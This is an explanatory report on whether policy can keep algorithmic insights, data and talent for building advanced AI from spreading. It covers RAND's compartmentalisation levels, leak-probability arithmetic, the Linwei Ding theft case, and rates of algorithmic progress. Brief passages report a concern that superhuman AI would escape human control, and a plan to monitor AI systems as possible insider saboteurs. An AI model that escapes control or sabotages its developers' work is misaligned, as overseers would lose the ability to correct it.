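# Whether talent, know-how and data barriers to building dangerous AI can be maintained by policy

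## What keeps most actors from building advanced AI, apart from chips?

The barriers to building advanced AI are scarce inputs that most would-be developers lack. Computing hardware is the most visible, and governments have acted on it first. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and a field of policy called compute governance now deals with tracking, licensing or denying access to advanced chips and data centres. Developers also need research ideas, training data and people with enough experience to make everything work together. Governments and companies can try to slow the spread of these inputs too, through secrecy, restraint in publishing, legal bans, export licences, rules on migration and employment, and controls on data and on the outputs of models. Whether such measures can hold depends on what each input does and how it passes from one holder to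 the next.

### The four inputs

Current AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called model weights. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of hardware as a policy tool, divides the inputs to training into compute, data and algorithms, with skilled people needed for all three.

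Compute means the hardware and the number of operations it performs. The largest models now take more than ten billion times as much compute as the largest models of 2010, according to *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI.

Building advanced AI also requires data. A language model gets its grammar, facts and programming skill from text that people wrote, and later from worked examples and people's ratings of its answers. The market for labelling data for this purpose was worth $5 billion in 2023, by one estimate.

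An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, sorts these insights by the stage at which they apply. Some improve training itself, like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Others apply after the main training run, such as the use of human ratings to turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. A third group makes a finished model cheaper to run or draws better answers from it. The transformer's inventors had roughly the same data and compute in 2017 as their predecessors, so the gain came from the idea. Such gains accumulate quickly, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability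 falls about sixfold each year.

Skilled people decide which ideas to test, assemble the data, write the code and keep the training run going, but they also depend on hardware. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments. Under this formula, a developer with half a rival's labour needs about 2.3 times the rival's compute to keep pace. Tadepalli borrowed the exponents from another writer's model and treats them as one possible choice, so the figure is only illustrative. It shows why a shortage of one input may make development more expensive without stopping it.

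Labour in the formula includes the work of AI systems. AP (2026), relying on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic, another leading AI company, was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli accounts for the growth in Anthropic's experimental compute and attributes less than half to AI. On either estimate, models now supply some of the skilled labour that developers once had to recruit, and those with the best models get it first.

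### Copyable inputs, physical inputs and people

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* judges that restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is "much more difficult" than restricting access to chips. A chip can be in only one place at a time, customs officers can stop it at a border, and people who do not have it cannot use it. Ideas and data can be copied, and the owner may never notice. The copies cannot be recalled, and one leak can supply any number of people.

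How hard knowledge is to protect depends on its form. Model weights are a single file, which a company can keep on a guarded server. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an insight usually exists in several places, such as source code, design documents, messages, slides for management and researchers' memories. A full training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much for an employee to memorize. But the core idea of the transformer can be explained in a short conversation, and experts at RAND's workshop thought an insight like it could leak through an overheard phone call. The report finds no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a developer cannot assume that its most important secrets will be easy to protect.

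Datasets are large, so they take longer to steal than an idea that can be stated in a sentence. But much of the raw text comes from the public internet, where rivals can collect it themselves.

Like a chip, a researcher works in only one place at a time, but researchers choose where they work. An engineer who changes employers also spreads know-how as well as moving their labour, because they bring knowledge to the new employer while their former colleagues keep theirs.

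Some of that know-how is written down, and a competent stranger could pick it up from a publication, a manual or a code file. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and passes mainly through practice and personal contact. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge sharing inside organisations, gives examples from technical work, including the reasons behind a design decision, the memory of past failures, and rules of thumb that nobody recorded. Most of this knowledge does not spread even when nobody keeps it secret, because the people who have it are busy and often do not know who could use it.

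Tacit knowledge spreads between companies through workers who change jobs. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, traced the moves of AI staff among more than 16,000 US companies, using 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested in AI, and the effect was two to three times as large as for ordinary information technology. It appeared only when the source firm had a flat hierarchy and experimented constantly. The sample covers businesses that use AI of all kinds, very few of which train frontier models, so the size of the effect can't be applied to the leading laboratories. But what a recruit can pass on there probably also depends on what they were able to learn by doing in their last job.

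Tacit knowledge spreads slowly, so it is a barrier that needs no enforcement, but AI may be weakening it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that language models can learn from experts' decisions and put the underlying knowledge into words, which interviews fail to do because experts struggle to describe their own reasoning. It names fields like manufacturing and drug discovery. Nobody has yet shown the same for training large models, although AI systems that already do much of that work are well placed to record the know-how involved.

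### Five routes out

Economists were studying diffusion, the spread of an ability from its first holders to others, long before AI. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, asked respondents in 130 industries to rate ways of learning about a rival's new technology from 1 ("not at all effective") to 7 ("very effective"). The table lists the average ratings beside the five routes by which AI know-how leaves its first holder.

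| Route | Measures meant to close it | 1987 rating, processes / products |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Publication restraint (withholding, delaying or trimming results); legal bans and export licences for technical information | 4.07 / 4.07 |
| Movement of people | Employment contracts, trade secret suits, visa and travel rules, licences for deemed exports (releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the country) | 4.02 / 4.08 for hiring; 3.64 / 3.64 for conversation |
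| Theft | Computer security, staff vetting, compartmentalisation (each person sees only what their work requires) | Not among the methods rated |
| Products that reveal it | Keeping weights private, limiting access to models, forbidding customers to train rival models on the outputs | 4.07 / 4.83 for reverse engineering |
| Independent discovery | None that acts on the knowledge itself; scarce compute and talent slow the search | 4.76 / 5.00 |

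Independent research ranked first for both processes and products. Licensing ranked second for processes, but there the owner sells the knowledge willingly. The survey is nearly forty years old, it records opinions, and its averages hide large differences between industries. Its ranking is still a problem for any policy of secrecy, because independent discovery involves no leak that the policy could stop.

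Copying was also expensive. In 58 of 127 industries, the typical answer was that duplicating a major new product without a patent would cost a competitor 51 to 75 per cent of what the innovator had spent on research and development. In another 40, the typical answer was 76 to 100 per cent. If something similar holds in AI, a leaked idea saves the recipient only part of the work.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, already keep much of their know-how unpublished by choice. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which released Anthropic's record of how well its models predict text before their later training, noted that labs "rarely share this kind of data". OpenAI had released its own record a month earlier, hoping that common measurements would help companies agree on limits. Because this secrecy is voluntary, a company can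 publish whenever it sees a reason to.

It is harder to stop people from changing employers, and companies bid heavily to hire them. Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025. Companies that lose staff sue competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because other intellectual property law protects AI technology poorly, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

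Developers give away know-how through their products. A model's answers and response times can hint at its design, and published weights reveal some of the methods used to build it. Customers can also use a model's outputs to train another model that acquires some of the same abilities, which is called distillation. Developers can reduce this exposure only by limiting what they offer customers.

### Why keep the barriers up, and why not

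The argument for restriction starts with the claim that a catastrophe becomes more likely as the number of capable developers grows. Suppose each developer has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, through accident or misuse. With five developers, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent. With fifty, it is nearly 40 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented. The argument assumes only that the risk per developer is more than negligible and does not shrink as the number of developers grows.

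In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider the risk substantial. They expect AI systems that surpass humans to escape human control by default, and they expect the open release of highly capable models to help malicious actors build biological weapons. They doubt that better defences would be enough, since some weapons are much easier to use than to defend against. One of their research questions is which levers exist besides compute and security.

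Those who favour wide access dispute the assumptions behind the arithmetic. More developers can also mean more people finding faults in one another's systems and building protections, so that the risk per developer falls as their number rises. Wide access also spreads the gains in medicine, energy and productivity, and sustains a body of researchers outside the companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that many professors have left for industry in part because universities lack compute, and warns that fewer people may then remain to train students or verify what companies claim. Restricting ideas and data as well would shrink that outside group further. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* makes a strategic case for wide access, arguing that the United States should compete by having the world adopt and depend on its AI, and that export denial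 is too narrow a tool for that.

When only a few actors have the knowledge to build advanced AI, they gain a power advantage over everyone else. Barnett and Scher take this concern seriously, even though proliferation alarms them. They rate a single US government project, with tight control over who has advanced AI, as low in misuse risk but high in the risk of war, of losing control of the AI, and of a lasting bad regime. They prefer an international halt, which would also bind those with the most advanced AI.

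Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and how far to trust the few who would keep it. The answer can differ from insight to insight. The case for secrecy is strong for a technique that eases weapons development and weak for one that improves medical reasoning, but many insights make models better at everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between diffusion and control of these insights "highly contested" and expect that it may change as capabilities do.

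### Small groups, rival companies, rival states

A measure that stops one kind of actor may have no effect on another. Small groups, such as terrorist cells or a few hobbyists, lack the compute for frontier training, and a stolen training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to use it. They have more to gain from cheap techniques for improving finished models, which they can apply to open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). They might also sell a stolen recipe to someone better equipped.

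Rival companies can use almost anything they learn. But contracts and trade secret law restrain them somewhat, because they have assets and a reputation to lose and can be taken to court if they are in the same country.

Rival states have both the resources to exploit an insight and intelligence services to steal it. RAND's scale of attackers runs from a lone amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Defences that stop the amateur may be useless against the state. States also have a particular reason to want ideas, because ideas can make up for missing chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading US models on several tests with about a tenth of the training compute, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit algorithmic innovations with at least part of that result. DeepSeek still spent heavily on hardware,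 with analysts putting the total at well over $500 million.

### Feasibility, durability and cost

There are three criteria for judging each measure. One is feasibility, which means that an enforcer could detect a breach and then do something about it. For example, an employer can see that an engineer has joined a competitor but can't easily find out what the engineer said there.

A measure's durability is how much later the target gets the knowledge than it would have without the measure. Delay is the right thing to count because few expect containment to be permanent. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models an actor as pursuing a capability once its value to that actor exceeds the cost of acquiring it. Controls raise that cost, but better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge lower it again, so more actors cross the threshold even if policy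 never changes. Sytsma concludes that controls give governments a limited period, which they should use to develop safeguards and defences further downstream.

A measure to maintain these barriers takes money and working time. It can also harm people it doesn't target, by keeping scientists from building on a result, workers from changing jobs, and outsiders from checking a company's claims. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an example of the last problem. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

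## Can developers keep algorithmic insights secret?

Developers can protect their methods without a new law, and they have a commercial reason to try. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in July 2026, is the most detailed study of how they could do so. It examines what a company would have to do to protect a given insight against a given class of attacker, but takes no position on which insights should stay secret.

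### How insights leak

The evidence is mainly expert judgment. Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten through written submissions. The researchers also conducted eight interviews and scanned the literature on AI security and past thefts of intellectual property. Participants judged which attackers could use each route to an insight and which defences would stop them. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared the two sets to see where the proposed defences were too weak or stricter than necessary.

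A high score for a route means that many experts thought it feasible, but it isn't evidence that such leaks are common. Only one participant had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, and nearly all the others came from security or intelligence work, so the group was probably better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much a restriction would slow research.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both an idea and its practical implementation as an insight, but not model weights, raw datasets or general knowledge that is already public. How secure an insight is depends on its size, where it exists, how many employees need it and whether outsiders can infer it from a finished product. The concept of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, is easy to recognise in use, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

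How much an attacker would want the insight also depends on whether it works on other models and hardware, and how long it stays valuable before someone improves on it or discovers it independently.

The report lists 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain an algorithmic insight. Thirty-eight come from an earlier RAND study of how to protect model weights. Most of the six new ones involve what employees say, what other people can see or overhear, and what former staff still know. Workshop participants gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which means getting information by recruiting, deceiving or questioning people. Insights can also leak without a spy, such as when an employee says too much at a conference or a party.

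The experts thought that even the weakest attackers could use some routes, including badly configured systems and former employees. These routes depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, so a company could buy excellent security software and still lose its secrets. A newer problem is that an internal coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show employees material from projects they have no permission to see.

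### Why weights are easier to lock up

A company can keep model weights on a few guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, as RAND's earlier study recommends for all but the most basic level of security. Staff can still use the model through an interface that doesn't give them access to the weights. The weights are also very large, so copying them takes time and produces traffic that a defender can look for.

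Algorithmic insights are hard to keep secret because researchers must understand a technique to apply it, and they take that understanding home. A company can keep an insight in fewer places, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider complete isolation extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run that model immediately. A stolen method takes more work to exploit, but the thief can apply it to every later model. For example, a rival that learned how to train models on human ratings before the technique became public could have made each of its later language models more useful.

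### Five levels of protection

RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which becomes stricter over five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and all of these are in addition to the company's protections for its model weights.

| Level | Intended attacker | New effects on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Few: standard login checks and monitoring of important devices |
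| 2 | A skilled individual with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it; staff get security training and leavers go through a formal exit procedure |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Codenamed compartments with their own confidentiality agreements; clear desks; no personal devices for research; software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff |
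| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state support | Remote work only from approved places; reviews of publications and social media; strict rules on foreign travel; a duty to report relationships; compulsory holidays; checks on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and state support | No remote work; government-style clearance; staff confined to one compartment; travel restrictions; possibly living quarters on site |

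These measures include compulsory holidays, which are meant to reveal irregularities that an employee can hide only while at work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company where one team has developed a training recipe that saves a great deal of compute. Dr Chen, who works on another team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data so that she can decide which data to collect next. With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but any employee can still open the recipe, so an attacker needs only one employee's account.

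At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who contacts the head of the other team. The team head sends a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe. This works only if managers use good judgment, because no technical barrier separates the teams. Level 3 adds a technical barrier. A member of the recipe team writes the summary and sends it through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged material.

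Level 4 requires two people to approve the transfer. Each copy carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient, and the restrictions also apply to any document Chen writes using the information. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who cannot see the technical content, two researchers prepare the answer, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry the answer between buildings on a storage device.

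Chen gets an answer at every level, but at the stricter ones she learns only what she thought to ask about. She cannot read the recipe and notice that one of its steps would solve a different problem on her own team. She must also repeat the procedure for each follow-up question. Research often depends on combining ideas from several areas, and the report acknowledges that this makes confining people to one compartment particularly hard in AI. The framework is qualitative, so it does not estimate how much the work would slow down.

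The participants agreed on the need for compartmentalisation, the danger from insiders and most of the basic measures in levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about physical protection: some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered them essential for defending against a state. Participants also disagreed strongly about the harm to productivity and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict measures would be disruptive, but they differed over whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

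The report describes levels 1 to 4 as "likely" to stop all or most of their intended attackers, but says only that level 5, the highest, "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. Secure buildings and staff clearances can take years to arrange and may require government help, so a company that waits until it has a secret worth $1 billion to an enemy will probably be too late to protect it at level 5. Companies may choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

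### How many people can keep a secret?

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows it has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that n people all keep it for the year is 0.99^n, which is about 90 per cent for ten people, 37 per cent for 100 and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but for any small risk, sharing a secret with ten times as many people roughly cancels out the benefit of making each person a tenth as likely to leak it.

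The same formula shows how long a secret might last. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year, the chance of a leak reaches one half after about 69 person-years. That is about seven years for a group of ten, eight months for 100 people and less than a month for 1,000.

Compartmentalisation can delay the leak of a complete method. Suppose a company divides a method among ten groups of 100 people, and nobody belongs to two groups. Some part of the method is still almost certain to leak within the year, because 1,000 people still hold secrets. But the chance that all ten parts leak is only about 1 per cent after one year and about 60 per cent after three. If an attacker needs every part, the division delays them, and some of the stolen parts may be out of date before they have the rest. The division helps much less if one part contains the central idea.

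The model gives every employee the same 1 per cent risk, but most may carry far less and a few much more. In that case, finding those few matters more than reducing the size of the group. The model also treats leaks as independent, although one insecure chat system can expose everyone's messages at once. It leaves out staff turnover too. People who leave remember what they learned, so the number who know a secret grows, and the company can no longer monitor those who have left.

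On the other hand, a leak does damage only if it reaches someone who can use it, and a stranger who overhears a remark in a restaurant may not pass it on. The formula also omits break-ins by outsiders and independent discovery, which can end a secret's value even if everyone who knows it keeps quiet.

### The 2024 case for a lockdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for much stricter secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He wrote that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He thought Chinese intelligence could easily get those secrets and predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12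 to 24 months.

Aschenbrenner argued that companies needed to protect insights years before they needed equally strong protection for weights. He thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the previous year, would do China little lasting good, but that researchers were already developing the methods that would produce AGI. He estimated that algorithmic progress made compute about three times as effective each year, and that American chip controls raised Chinese developers' compute costs perhaps threefold. On those figures, a Chinese rival that stole one year's progress would fully offset the controls. This assumes the rival could not have made the same progress itself, and DeepSeek's algorithmic innovations are a partial counterexample.

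*Situational Awareness* proposed protecting algorithmic insights in two stages. Companies would first copy the habits of secretive trading firms, which keep their methods private even though an employee could reportedly give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. Aschenbrenner thought this would be enough against ordinary commercial espionage. To protect against a determined state, he wanted researchers to work in government-standard secure rooms, with security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. He believed only a government could provide this.

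Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic insights could be kept secret because only dozens of people at each company needed to know how to implement a given breakthrough. Under the leak formula, if each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a year, a group of fifty has about a 60 per cent chance of keeping it for that year, whereas a group of thousands has almost none. He conceded that more people might need to know the basic idea, which for a compact insight like the transformer may be most of what a capable rival needs.

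He also answered the objection that security would slow American companies down. A measure that slows one company by 10 per cent may put it behind domestic competitors, so no company wants to act first. If all of them adopted the same measure, he argued, the country would keep a lead built at 90 per cent speed, which is better than losing the whole lead to theft. The reasoning about competition is sound and supports common rules. His comparison between a lead built at 90 per cent speed and no lead at all is less convincing, because it assumes that everything leaks without the measures and nothing leaks with them. Real security would prevent only some thefts, so the benefit could be much smaller while the slowdown stayed the same.

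His deadline passed in mid-2026. Outsiders can't easily check the prediction, since a successful theft may never become public.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Aschenbrenner pointed to one known theft, by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom the Justice Department had recently charged. Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The documents described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, and some contained chip designs. Prosecutors said he began taking them while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. In 2023 he founded his own company in China. Prosecutors cited documents indicating plans to reproduce and upgrade Google's platform there, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google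 engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026).

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the trade secret convictions but threw out all seven for espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as the espionage charges required.

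Each of those seven counts carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, which consisted of five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

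The case shows that the law can punish an insider, but the punishment came late. Prosecutors first charged Ding 22 months after the thefts began, and more than four years passed before his sentence. An insight that goes out of date quickly would have lost most of its value by then. The theft also did not require great skill. Chhabria called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it continued for almost a year. Prosecutors also had documents to show the jury. An engineer who explained the same ideas to a new employer from memory would leave much less evidence, and companies that bring their own trade secret suits face the same difficulty.

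RAND's level 3 measures are aimed at employees like Ding and work best against people who take files. Limits on access would have reduced what one person could collect, and software that detects unusual copying might have caught the thefts sooner.

### What developers have committed to

OpenAI tightened its internal secrecy in 2025. Employees could work on or discuss a project only if they had clearance for it, a practice the company calls "information tenting". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that while OpenAI was developing o1, an early reasoning model, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that barriers between teams covered code, data and conversations. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans and kept some systems off the internet. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's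 Security Lockdown*, the company acted because it believed Chinese rivals were systematically stealing its advances.

These measures don't correspond to a single RAND level. Project-by-project clearance resembles the formal compartments of level 3, and RAND lists biometric access for high-risk areas at level 4. But press accounts cannot show how consistently a company enforces its rules, or whether it has closed the simpler gaps that the lower levels address.

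Public safety commitments focus on protecting model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced stronger security to keep attackers from obtaining them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, also focuses on weights. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that the whole industry protect weights with security roughly equal to RAND's level 4, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. The policy also recommends internal compartmentalisation, mainly to stop employees and AI systems from misusing models or sabotaging the company's work. It mentions trade secrets chiefly as a reason to redact published risk reports, and those redactions make outside scrutiny harder.

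The emphasis on weights makes sense for a policy about catastrophic misuse, because a thief can use stolen weights at once. Anthropic may still protect its insights, since it has commercial reasons to guard them and withholds details of its security from the public. But outsiders have no published standard for protecting insights by which to judge the company.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) proposed a small "mock secure research environment" to find out how extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls, would change the company's work. Anthropic later postponed the first phase from May to September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. By May, early discussions had made the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

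Anthropic reported in October that it had built prototypes of isolated environments and was running work in them to measure how much they reduce productivity. The roadmap gives no figure for the loss, although one would help settle the dispute among RAND's experts. The company had done less on physical controls. Its next step is to put some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments. That would protect weights more directly than ideas, which researchers would still discuss outside.

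In the roadmap, Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI systems to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. These searches could reveal an employee who collects material from many projects. But the records would also put information about those projects in one place and give an AI system access to it, whereas compartmentalisation depends on keeping that information separate. The records would need at least as much protection as the most valuable secret they contain.

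## How long does withheld knowledge stay out of others' reach?

Even if a developer prevents every leak, its secret loses value once outsiders find the same technique or an alternative that does the same job. Public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, is a well-documented case. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the main methods in the early 1970s and kept them classified. Academics in the United States found and published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, but it had the methods to itself for only a few years.

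Independent discoveries of the same thing are common in the history of science. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. Their list can't show what share of all discoveries were made more than once, but it suggests that once the groundwork is public, several people can often take the next step. A recent example is from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic separately found cryptographic weaknesses.

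The more teams are searching for a technique, the sooner one of them finds it. Suppose ten rival teams work independently, and each would need five years on average to succeed. If each team is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the first success takes an average of 5 ÷ 10 years, or six months. If that team publishes, the other nine have the technique too. So a developer that withholds a technique keeps it from others only until another team finds and publishes it.

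Outsiders may also reach the same performance through other improvements, without ever finding the withheld technique. How soon they do so depends on the general rate of algorithmic progress.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because developers improve their methods and enlarge their models at the same time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, separated the two effects statistically. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well each predicted the next piece of text in three standard collections. They started from a known relation between a model's prediction error L, its size N and the amount of its training data D:

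L = A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. They gave each model an "effective" size and an "effective" amount of data, both of which grow exponentially with its publication date. A model from 2022 therefore counts as larger than a model from 2016 with the same N. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective size and effective data.

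By this method, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 14 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only the main training run, and its data end in 2023.

Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold a year uses newer models and measures their capability by test scores. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To isolate the effect of compute, they examined three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among frontier models, better methods added 0.297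 points a year with compute held fixed. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The result depends heavily on which model family the researchers use. Llama 2 alone gives about fourfold progress a year, Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they tracked the models with the most efficient methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

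Prices are another measure of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate based on the cost of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, that cost falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A reader objected that the result depends on a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous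 amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That is a good reason not to treat 60 as the rate of research progress. But such cases still matter for estimating how soon followers can match a leader's model with much less compute, since leaders are sometimes wasteful.

Summaries of the field give different ranges depending on which studies they include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, gives 3- to 60-fold.

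### When does a secret stop saving compute?

These rates allow a rough estimate of a secret's useful life. Suppose a technique lets its holder reach some level of performance with 1/k of the compute that others need, and that everyone else's methods improve by a factor of g a year. After t years, the others need only 1/g^t of the compute they needed at the start. They match the holder's original cost when g^t = k, which gives:

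t = ln k / ln g

The table shows the result in years for three sizes of saving. The values of g are the slow end of the estimate by Ho and colleagues, a typical historical rate, Epoch AI's central estimate and the top of MIRI's range.

| Saving from the secret (k) | g = 1.8 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 times | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 times | 7.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

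The advantage lasts in proportion to the logarithm of the saving, so a hundredfold saving lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one. At the usual estimates of g, even an exceptional insight keeps its owner ahead for only a few years, and a merely useful one for months.

The formula measures how long outsiders need to reach the point where the holder started. Meanwhile, the holder can adopt everyone else's improvements. If its technique still gives a tenfold saving on top of them, it stays ten times as efficient as its rivals until they find the technique. A company in a race may therefore keep its lead for longer than the formula implies. A government trying to stop one dangerous capability from spreading has only the time in the table, because followers can acquire that capability without catching up to the leader.

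The calculation also holds the others' compute fixed. If their compute grows by a factor of h a year, the time falls to ln k / ln(gh). Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A rival whose compute grows that fast and whose methods improve threefold a year would cancel a tenfold advantage in about ten months. A rival without access to advanced chips could not expand its compute so quickly.

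Progress is also less smooth than a constant g suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer. Most of the rest came from one correction to the balance between model size and training data. If the withheld knowledge is a breakthrough of that kind, others may improve very slowly until they find it too. The study also found that the gains were far smaller at small scale, so a group with little compute is unlikely to catch up at the rate that applies to large companies.

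Secrecy can itself lower g. The measured rates come from a period when researchers published much of their work, so they include the effect of sharing. One company withholding one technique hardly changes the overall rate. But if all the leading companies withhold everything, their followers have less to build on, and the formula underestimates the delay.

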